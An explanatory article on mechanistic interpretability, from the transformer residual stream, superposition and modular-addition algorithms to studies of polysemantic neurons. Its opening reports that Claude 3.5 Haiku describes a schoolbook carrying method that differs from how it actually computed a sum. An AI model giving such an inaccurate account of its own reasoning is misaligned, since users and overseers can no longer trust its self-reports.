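# Unexpected structure inside large language models: what mechanistic interpretability has found and how much it shows

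## What is inside a language model and what researchers expected to find

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum, and the other computes its last digit. But when a user asks how it arrived at 95, the model writes out the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

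A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions. Its constants, called weights, start out random and change slightly with every batch of text during training. The main training task is to predict the next piece of text. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need only design this training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out those mechanisms from the weights and the activations, which are the numbers the network computes while processing an input.

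Researchers disagree about how much the term "mechanistic interpretability" covers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use it only for work that both examines a model's internals and tests causal claims by changing them. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, use it for any work that describes the internals, including studies that read activations without changing them.

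### From a prompt to the next word

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". It got from the prompt to that answer in the following way.

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Each token has its own row in a learned table, and that row is a vector, or list of numbers, called the token's embedding. The model then keeps a running vector for each token position, called the residual stream. Each vector contains from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The model's layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model) update these vectors in turn, and each layer has two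 parts.

The attention part moves information between positions, using many heads that run side by side. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from that position and from every earlier one. It compares them by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A function called softmax turns these match scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head uses the weights to average another set of vectors, called values, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream at the current position. If a head puts most of its weight on "Dallas" while processing the final "is", it therefore carries information about Dallas to the position where the model predicts the next word.

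The feed-forward part, or MLP, works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies its own fixed vector by this activation and adds the product to the stream.

After the last layer, the model computes the dot product of the vector at the final position with a separate learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model gives "Austin" the highest probability, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

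In all of this, no layer overwrites the stream. Each one adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their analysis on the consequence. Write e for the embedding at the final position, and aₖ and mₖ for what the attention and MLP parts of layer k add there. With n layers, the final vector h is

h = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + aₙ + mₙ

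If u is the learned vector for "Austin", the score for "Austin" is

u·h = u·e + u·a₁ + u·m₁ + … + u·aₙ + u·mₙ

Every term is a single number, the amount by which one part of the network directly raised or lowered the score. Each attention term splits further, since a layer's attention output is the sum of what its heads produce. The term u·e depends only on the last token, "is", so it has the same value whether the prompt mentions Dallas or Oakland. The information that singles out Austin must therefore have reached the final position through attention heads. The term u·e can express which token tends to follow which, and Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" after "Barack".

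The split into terms is exact only if the model's scaling factors are held at their values for the given prompt, because the model rescales the stream before each part uses it, by a factor that varies with the input. The terms also measure only direct contributions. A head in layer 3 changes the input to every later layer, so it can have a tiny term and still determine the answer.

### Features, directions and circuits

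Most of the vocabulary for what the parts do comes from an essay about image recognition, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). Olah and colleagues had, by their own account, spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, chiefly in a vision network called InceptionV1. They put forward three claims, which they labelled speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions; weights connect features into circuits; and analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks, which they called universality. They modelled the list on three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. For universality they offered only "anecdotal" evidence, a couple of simple visual features that recurred in several networks. Interest in what hidden units represent was much older, and Barez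 and colleagues trace it to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in the 1980s, but the 2020 essay gave it a research programme. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues extended the programme to transformers. They began with models of at most two layers and left out the MLPs, where they said they had had much less success.

The word "feature" now usually means a property of the input or upcoming output that the network represents. For the token "dog", Rai and colleagues suggest the features "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". A direction is a vector in the space of activations. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent features as directions, and that a feature's strength is how far the activation extends along its direction.

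Suppose the residual stream held only three numbers, and training had produced these directions, each of length one:

- Texas: (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- California: (0.8, −0.6, 0)
- a capital city comes next: (0, 0, 1)

An activation with Texas at strength 5 and "capital" at strength 2 is 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 2). Its dot product with the Texas direction recovers the strength of Texas, 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 2 = 5. Its dot product with the California direction is 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0. Subtracting five units of Texas and adding five of California swaps the states and gives (4, −3, 2). The dot products are now 5 for California, 0 for Texas, and still 2 for "capital".

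No single coordinate stands for Texas here. The first is positive for both states, so anyone looking at it alone would see it respond to two different things. The three directions are perpendicular, so they do not interfere with one another. A fourth feature would have to overlap with at least one of them. Researchers use the term superposition for storing more features than there are dimensions by letting them overlap in this way.

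Barez and colleagues distinguish two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The strong version says that linear features are the best representation of every concept, and the weak version says this is true only of some concepts. They consider the weak version well supported, but cite a growing list of counterexamples to the strong one, including algorithms that depend on nonlinear transformations. They conclude that linearity is a useful approximation in some settings. Researchers have also not agreed on what a feature is. Barez and colleagues require that a feature influence the model's behaviour, whereas Olah and colleagues define it as a quantity that depends on the input. Lindsey and colleagues call their own notion fuzzy.

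A circuit is a set of features or components in the network, together with the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable task. Olah and colleagues used the word for features connected by weights, and later researchers extended it to sets of attention heads and MLPs. For the Dallas prompt, a circuit in the original sense might lead from a Dallas feature to a Texas feature, and then from Texas and "capital" together to a feature that raises the score of "Austin".

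### What researchers expected

A finding is surprising only if people expected something else, and it is not always easy to establish who did. The expectation with the clearest history is that each neuron stands for one concept. Sharkey and colleagues connect early studies of single artificial neurons with the "Neuron Doctrine" in neuroscience, which holds that the individual neuron is the structural and functional unit of the nervous system. Researchers found that some neurons, which they call polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things, so the idea fails as a general rule. But Hinton's theoretical work had suggested as early as 1981 that representations need not line up with single neurons, so the discovery probably surprised some people more than others.

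Anthropic's team set out to show that Claude did not plan ahead when it wrote rhyming verse. They assumed that it wrote word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end of the line, but they found that features for the rhyme word were already active before the line began. Others in the field had expected some planning. In the LessWrong discussion *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a researcher on the project wrote that many people, including the researcher, had long believed that good next-word prediction requires looking more than one word ahead. For example, to answer "An astronomer", a model must settle on a word that begins with a vowel before it writes "An".

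The third expectation, that networks pick up surface statistics and have no model of what the text or image is about, is harder to attribute to particular researchers. Olah and colleagues report that in their experience the belief that vision networks detect nothing beyond texture was "quite common". Some evidence supported this belief. Sharkey and colleagues cite studies in which image models recognised elephants more by their hide than by their shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them.

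For language, the analysis by Elhage and colleagues makes the idea precise. A transformer with no layers can learn only which token tends to follow which. One layer of attention, without an MLP, adds patterns in which an earlier token changes the odds for the next one. On the surface-statistics view, larger models would hold a vast stock of such associations and little else. Anthropic's researchers had to rule out a similar, mundane explanation, that the model might have memorised huge addition tables or seen the Dallas question and its answer during training. For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found an intermediate Texas step that operates alongside a shortcut. This is evidence against pure memorisation, though it also means that the memorisation account was partly right.

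### Kinds of evidence

The evidence for claims about what a network represents varies widely in strength. Observation, in which a researcher records which inputs activate a neuron or feature, is relatively weak evidence. Olah and colleagues did this for neurons that appeared to detect curves. The photographs that activated each neuron most strongly contained curves at a particular angle. When the researchers rotated those photographs, the first neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle began to respond. It is hard to tell from observation alone whether a neuron detects an object or a texture that usually accompanies it.

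In decoding, a researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from the activations, or applies the model's final scoring step to an intermediate layer to see which tokens already score highly there (the "logit lens"). Success shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. In the three-number example, anyone can compute the dot product and find Texas at strength 5, even if no later layer does an equivalent calculation.

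To learn whether the model uses the information, researchers intervene by changing an activation during a run and watching the output. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated California features in their place, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence that the Texas step matters, but it does not explain the mechanism. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention that changes behaviour supports a far weaker claim than precisely identifying what produces that behaviour.

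The most demanding test of a description of what part of a model does is to build a replacement from it and see whether the replacement behaves like the original. A vague description cannot pass, because building the replacement requires specific weights. Olah and colleagues set every weight of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, following their own account of the algorithm, and the result behaved much like the trained neurons. But they acknowledged that the trained neurons might occasionally respond to something other than curves, and that they did not understand the role of many of the smaller weights.

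This ordering has a basis in Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which distinguishes questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) states that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies the hierarchy to interpretability. Observation and decoding both belong to the lowest level, association, so a larger dataset or a more accurate probe cannot by itself show that a model relies on the information the probe decodes.

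Interventions, too, can test different claims, including whether a cause was necessary and whether it was sufficient. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates Pearl's levels with aspirin and a headache, and the example can be extended to show the difference. Suppose a headache goes away after an aspirin, a glass of water and a nap. If the headache would have persisted without the aspirin, the aspirin was necessary. If the aspirin would have cured it without the water or the nap, the aspirin was sufficient. It can be sufficient without being necessary, because the nap alone might also have cured the headache.

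Researchers test whether a component of a network is necessary by removing it (ablation), and whether it is sufficient by keeping it and disabling the rest. When they remove one component, others sometimes compensate, which researchers call the hydra effect. The removed component then looks unnecessary even though the network normally relies on it.

In a null comparison, researchers repeat an analysis where the claimed structure cannot exist, for example on an untrained network with random weights. It serves the same purpose as giving some people in a drug trial a sugar pill to see how many recover without the drug. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's decision, show why this matters. Barez and colleagues cite work in which some methods for drawing these maps proved insensitive to the model's parameters. If a map looks much the same whatever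 the weights are, it cannot be evidence of what the network learned, however sensible the highlighted regions look. Likewise, if a probe recovers a property from an untrained network about as well as from a trained one, its accuracy is no reason to think training put the property there.

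## Small networks whose workings were recovered in full

Replacing a network with a description of how it works is easiest when the network is small and does only one job. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that does addition modulo 113. It reads two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and has to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so the researchers could run the network on all of them. The network was a transformer with one layer, four attention heads, 512 neurons and fewer than 230,000 weights. They trained it on 30% of the questions and used the other 70% to test whether it had learned to add.

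### Numbers as angles

Nanda and colleagues found that a small network trained to add modulo 113 had learned a version of clock arithmetic, with 113 positions around the dial instead of 12. Ordinary clock arithmetic is addition modulo 12, and it can be done by adding angles. Measured clockwise from the top of the dial, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. They add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60. The number at 60 degrees is 2, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

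The network works with the cosine and sine of each angle. Its embedding table turns the number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is the angle that one step adds (30 degrees on the clock). The attention heads and neurons then combine the two inputs according to these identities:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

For 9 and 5 the results are 0.5 and 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees. The output weights then give every candidate answer c a score:

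cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

Each possible output has its own fixed c, so the weights can store cos(wc) and sin(wc) as constants. On the clock, the correct answer, 2, scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, directly opposite 2, scores −1.

On a single dial with 113 marks, the right answer scores 1 and the answers beside it score 0.998, so the dial barely separates them. The trained network has five dials and sums their scores. Adding 1 moves the hand 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 marks, depending on the dial. If the dials count equally, the right answer totals 5 and the answer one too high totals about −2.

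The first clue was that activations throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. Nanda and colleagues then tested the proposed formula. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the output scores. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one dial explained more than 85% of the variance. When the researchers replaced those neurons' activations with the values from the formulas, accuracy did not change, and the loss (the penalty for putting probability on wrong answers) rose by 3%.

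They also measured how deleting parts of the network's computation changed its loss. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss significantly, whereas deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%. They identified ten directions in the neurons' activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only the parts of the activations along these directions halved the loss. Deleting those parts raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

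Nanda and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they call this a full recovery of the algorithm, since the formulas are approximate and fit 79 neurons less well. But deleting the leftover activity improved the network's performance, which should have worsened if that activity had been a second method of adding.

### Grokking

The network learned the training questions before it learned the method. Early in training, it answered those questions almost perfectly but failed on ones it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the data (epochs), its accuracy on unseen questions climbed to nearly 100%. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) were the first to report such late jumps from chance to perfect performance, which they called grokking.

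Because they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could track how it developed. At many points during training they measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how much worse it did on its training questions without them. For the first 1,400 epochs the network memorised, and the five frequencies played no part. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the network still did poorly on unseen questions, but removing the frequencies harmed its performance on training questions more and more, because the angle method was already forming. Then, up to about epoch 14,000, the memorised answers faded and the loss on unseen questions dropped suddenly. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to other mathematical operations, noise from the memorised solution had drowned out the general one until then.

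The cause was probably weight decay, a training setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. The angle method needs smaller weights than a stored list of answers, so weight decay favours it once the network has both. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never grokked. Early in training, when the network had only memorised its answers, it did not rely on the five frequencies, so they came from later training and not from the architecture.

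The delay depends on the set-up. When Nanda and colleagues used enough training data, the gap between training and test performance disappeared. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when a jump would come, because their measures depend on the five frequencies, which they knew only from the finished network.

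### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. In one network, they held the attention weights constant, so that the same share of each number's vector reached the output position whatever the numbers were. The clock method has to multiply something computed from a by something computed from b, and Zhong and colleagues attribute that ability to attention. The altered network still placed its numbers on circles and learned to add, but it used a different method that averages the two vectors.

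Picture two arrows from the centre of a clock face, one to 9 and one to 5. Their average points at 7 and is half as long as either. The arrows to 11 and 3 average to one that points at 1. Both pairs add up to 2, and 7 and 1 lie on one straight line through the centre. The averages of all pairs with the same sum lie on the same line, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the average is closest to. Zhong and colleagues compare the regions around these lines to slices of pizza. Finding the slice takes absolute values, which neurons that replace negative numbers with zero can easily compute. The score for answer c is now

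|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the clock score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For 9 and 5 the factor is 0.5. For 10 and 4 it is zero, because the arrows point in opposite directions and cancel. The arrows to 9 and 3 also cancel, so the average is the same for 10 + 4 and 9 + 3 even though their answers differ.

A dial with 59 marks has no exact opposites, but the signal is still weak for pairs that are nearly opposite. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers nearly opposite each other on one circle are usually closer together on another. Its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle, 91.4% with three, and 100% with all six.

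Zhong and colleagues also used the extra factor to tell the methods apart. On single circles, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the altered network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. They then varied how much the attention could depend on the input. Networks with little variable attention mostly used the pizza method and those with a lot mostly used the clock method, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two. Wider networks needed more variable attention before they mostly used the clock method.

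Both kinds of network answer correctly, so a researcher who saw only the answers could not tell which algorithm produced them. How different the algorithms are depends partly on the level of description. Both rely on circles and end in a sum of cosines, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single algorithm at a more abstract level. At the level of individual operations, though, one method multiplies and the other averages, and only the averaging method fails on opposite pairs.

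### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found a much starker difference between networks with the same output. Each network draws a single image by taking a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returning its colour. Because the input is just a position, the researchers could also display every neuron's activity as a picture.

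One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing which ones should have offspring. Kumar and colleagues conventionally trained a network of the same shape, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull. The two skulls look the same. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to parts such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show a disorderly patchwork, and the two halves of the image match only at the final layer.

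The researchers then varied single weights. In the bred network, this could open the skull's mouth or close one eye, and the image was still a skull. In the trained network, it distorted the image and nearly always broke the symmetry. The researchers call the trained network's internal structure a fractured entangled representation, and they suspect that large language models also have such representations and generalise less well as a result.

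The networks in this comparison are very different from language models. They are tiny feedforward networks, each producing one image. The conventional training covered every pixel, so it did not reward a solution that would also work on unseen inputs, whereas Nanda and colleagues held back 70% of the questions. Kumar and colleagues wonder whether a network trained on many skulls would represent symmetry once. The experiment also does not isolate gradient descent, the standard training procedure, as the cause. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which evolved networks also became bloated when the skull or another image was a fixed target.

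Their evidence from language models is thin. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the items were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-3 may use separate mechanisms to add different things, but its answers alone can't establish that, just as perfect skull images from two networks can't establish that the networks share a mechanism. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but that doesn't show whether its internals are tidier or it just covers more cases.

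Apparent disorder can also come from how researchers look at a network. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reported that networks trained on modular multiplication used all frequencies about equally, rather than a small set like the five used for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a workshop paper, argues that the numbers were in the wrong order. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat. Counting places from zero, 2 is at place 2 and 6 is at place 3. The places add up to 5, and the number at place 5 is also 5, which is the remainder when 2 × 6 = 12 is divided by 7. In this order, multiplication becomes addition on a circle, and the multiplication networks also show a few clear frequencies.

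Kumar and colleagues anticipated a related objection, that their disordered skull network might look orderly along other axes. They tried another set of axes and also changed the weights in random directions, and the disorder remained. The weight changes are better evidence because their effects are visible in the picture itself, but they do not rule out a regularity that nobody has thought to look for.

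### Five features in two dimensions

The addition network's residual stream had 128 dimensions, far more than the ten or so directions it needed. Language models may well have too few dimensions to give every feature its own separate direction, and the superposition hypothesis is that they represent them all by letting the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that training can produce this kind of overlap in a very simple network.

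The input x is a list of feature strengths. Each feature is zero with some fixed probability, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a shorter vector h and tries to get the original back:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction assigned to feature i. The second line takes the dot product of h with each direction, adds that feature's bias (a constant in b), and applies ReLU, which sets negative results to zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error between x′ and x.

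A network that represents five features in two dimensions can give two of them perpendicular directions and drop the other three, or it can space all five evenly, 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a pentagon. Suppose it uses the pentagon, and feature 1 is active at strength 1 while the others are off. The dot product of the resulting vector with feature 1's own direction is 1. With each of the two neighbouring directions, the dot product should be 0 but is cos 72° = 0.31. With each of the two directions further away, it is cos 144° = −0.81.

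Without the ReLU, the pentagon is a bad bargain. For a purely linear network with equally important features, Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result to get a loss of roughly

Σᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first sum is the loss from features that the network leaves out, and the second is the loss from interference. Dropping three features gives a loss of 3. The pentagon leaves out no features, but its interference gives a loss of 5 × (2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or about 7.5. The ReLU sets the −0.81 readings to zero, which is their correct value. Only the 0.31 readings then add to the pentagon's loss, which falls to about 0.95, below the loss from dropping three features.

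A bias of −0.31 brings the neighbours' readings down to zero too, but it also lowers feature 1's reading to 0.69. Lengthening all five directions to 1.20 and setting the bias to −0.45 brings feature 1 back to 1 and keeps the other four at 0. The trained networks used only a slight negative bias, presumably because a large one also weakens the readings of features that are only weakly active. With the length and bias above, a feature active at strength 0.5 would read 0.28.

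All of this assumes that one feature is active at a time. With the same lengths and bias, two active features give the following:

| Features active at strength 1 | Readings for features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

In the last row, the network misses both features that are present and reports one that is absent. The directions for features 1 and 3 add up to a vector that points exactly along the direction for feature 2, so the combination of 1 and 3 differs from 2 alone only in the vector's length.

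The harm from these collisions depends on how often two or more features are active together. If each of the five features is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, this happens in 2.3% of inputs, and the network gains more from the extra features than it loses to collisions. If each is active half the time, it happens in 81% of inputs, and the pentagon arrangement is useless.

Elhage and colleagues found that the trained networks stored more features when each feature was active less often. One example used five features of unequal importance. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and dropped the fifth. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The changes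 between such arrangements were abrupt.

Larger versions produced shapes that Elhage and colleagues had not expected. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra in separate parts of the space. The result seemed almost too elegant to the researchers, who thought some of it was probably peculiar to their model. Features that tend to occur together, as many do in real text, also make the shapes less regular. The amount of superposition depends on training choices too, and *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that it changes with weight decay. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which makes all features equally important, describes conditions under which some features overlap while the network drops others entirely.

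The number of directions that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so high-dimensional spaces have much more room than a flat pentagon. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest that a real network may be a noisy, compressed version of a much larger one in which each feature has its own neuron.

### What small networks leave open

The researchers chose the toy model's features and how rarely each would occur, whereas in a language model they would have to discover the features. The toy model therefore shows that superposition can arise through ordinary training, but studies of neurons in real models are needed to determine whether it explains their behaviour. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what generalises.

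The addition network was also easier to understand than a language model. It does one task with one circuit, though Nanda and colleagues still needed a great deal of manual work to decipher it. They could recognise what they found because the mathematics of waves on a circle already existed. For most of what a language model does, such as continuing a story, nobody has an algorithm to compare it with. Researchers also can't test a language model on every possible prompt, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ prompts of just five tokens. Any description of its workings therefore rests on a sample.

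A language model also doesn't have to add numbers the way a network trained only on addition does, and researchers have had to study how language models add separately. Even among networks trained only to add, circular embeddings are less common in deeper ones. By a strict criterion, Zhong and colleagues found them in 34% of their one-layer transformers, but in only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. They left the workings of the non-circular networks for later study.

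## What single neurons respond to, and a few extreme values

The image network InceptionV1 has a neuron, 4e:55, that fires for the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues made it a standard example of a polysemantic neuron in *Zoom In*. The images they generated to activate the neuron as strongly as possible showed the eyes and whiskers of cats and the shiny fronts of cars, so they concluded that it wasn't detecting some subtle feature the two share.

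Olah and colleagues also found a neuron in the same network that responded cleanly to cars. The next layer spread the car signal over several neurons that mostly responded to dogs. Since the network already had a car neuron, the spreading looked like a way to use fewer neurons, and they called it superposition.

### Labels for 307,200 neurons

If most neurons resemble 4e:55, a list of what each one responds to won't explain much. *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAI's attempt to make such a list for the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, its 2019 language model. For each neuron, GPT-4 received text excerpts with the neuron's activation marked on every token and produced a short label. GPT-4 then used only the label to estimate the neuron's activations on other excerpts. The label's score was the correlation between the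 estimated and real activations.

Only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, had a label that scored above 0.7, which corresponds to explaining about half of the variance. These scores came from a mix of random excerpts and excerpts that strongly activated the neuron. On random excerpts alone, 732 neurons had a label that scored above 0.7. Labels written by human contractors also scored poorly.

A neuron can fail this test because it responds to several different things, because GPT-4 wrote a bad label, or because GPT-4 estimated the neuron's activations badly from a good label. For example, the label "Canadian cities" might be right without showing that the neuron fires twice as strongly on "Toronto" as on "Ottawa". The 1.7% therefore doesn't show that hardly any neurons have a single meaning, although many people read it that way.

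In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a neuron is more likely to have a clear meaning if it reappears whenever someone trains the same kind of model. They ran 100 million tokens through five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights, and compared every neuron in one model with every neuron in the others. They counted a neuron as universal if it correlated with its best match much more strongly than with the best match among randomly mixed neurons. Depending on the model, 1% to 5% of neurons passed. Most of these had clear meanings, such as a particular letter or the previous token.

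The other 95% or more of neurons could still represent features found in every model. The comparison pairs single neurons, so it misses a feature that one model represents with one neuron and another represents with two.

### Circuits made of neurons

Results like these led researchers to use sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. The usual reason, which Barez and colleagues still give in 2026, is that many of the features found this way come much closer to having one meaning than individual neurons do.

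Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage. Researchers had often used the coordinates of an MLP's output as the baseline, but each coordinate is a sum over thousands of neurons. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations instead.

Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Let m be the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one. The researchers picked out a set of neurons (the circuit) and replaced the activations of all others with their averages over many sentences. They then did the reverse, and averaged only the circuit. If m₀ is the value of m when they average everything, the two measures are

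faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m₀) / (m of the whole model − m₀)

completeness = (m with only the circuit averaged − m₀) / (m of the whole model − m₀)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 4 in the whole model and 0 when everything is averaged. If the circuit alone gives 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. If the model without the circuit gives 0.2, the completeness is 0.05, which means the rest of the model produces little of the preference.

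Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. When the researchers chose the neurons with integrated gradients, a standard way to estimate how much each part contributes, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. Choosing them with a newer method, RelP, removed this difference. RelP estimates contributions in a copy of the network whose nonlinear steps are frozen at their values for the given input. With RelP, about 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on held-out sentences. The number of distinct neurons may be even lower, because a neuron is counted once for each token position where it matters.

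The test was narrow because the sentences came from four simple templates. Arora and colleagues also repeated the study of the Dallas prompt in the chat version of the model. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the answer by steering them. So the computation runs through few neurons, at least on tasks like these, but this doesn't establish whether a person can say what each neuron does.

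### The cat-and-car neuron again

Nick Cammarata had worked on both *Zoom In* and OpenAI's labelling project. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire on 15 October 2026, he argued that he and much of the field had misread their evidence. He now thinks neuron 4e:55 responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

The best support for the V-shape explanation comes from images that are neither cats nor cars. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. A neuron that merely combined cat features with car features would not be expected to fire for a pool table. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October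 to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. This is a weaker claim than calling the neuron a V detector. It explains why cats and cars activate the same neuron, but leaves open whether a bare V on a white page would activate it as strongly as a cat does.

The essay's other evidence from vision concerns the last layer of InceptionV1, where researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. This is a problem for the idea that a shortage of neurons forces unrelated things to share a neuron, because the shortage should have been just as bad in the improved network. On the other side, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders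 to the network's early layers and split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. But a successful split doesn't show that the parts were unrelated, since one could also split a V-shape neuron into cats and cars.

Cammarata calls the alternative recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond during training to new things related to what it already responds to. One language neuron responded to "iy", then to "diy", then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another fired mostly on "pr" but also on web addresses containing Base64, which encodes data as random-looking letters and digits. When he decoded the Base64, he found words with "pr".

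A clever enough reader can find a link between almost any set of things. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic commentary, illustrates this danger with an imaginary neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which are produced in Italy. That explanation is weak on its own, because Italy produces a great many things. It becomes more credible if the neuron also fires for Parmesan and does not fire for French sports cars.

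It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that a direction responds to unrelated things when it tracks a single concept. A commenter on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. The inputs that activate it would look unrelated to a researcher who had never studied thermodynamics.

### What the 90% counts

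IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports on Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main function, about 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

In newer models such as Qwen and Llama, a neuron has two "poles", the positive and negative sides of its activation. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, passes one of them (the gate) through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other. The product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the neuron can either add its output vector to the stream or subtract it. A GPT-2 neuron's activation, by contrast, never falls far below zero.

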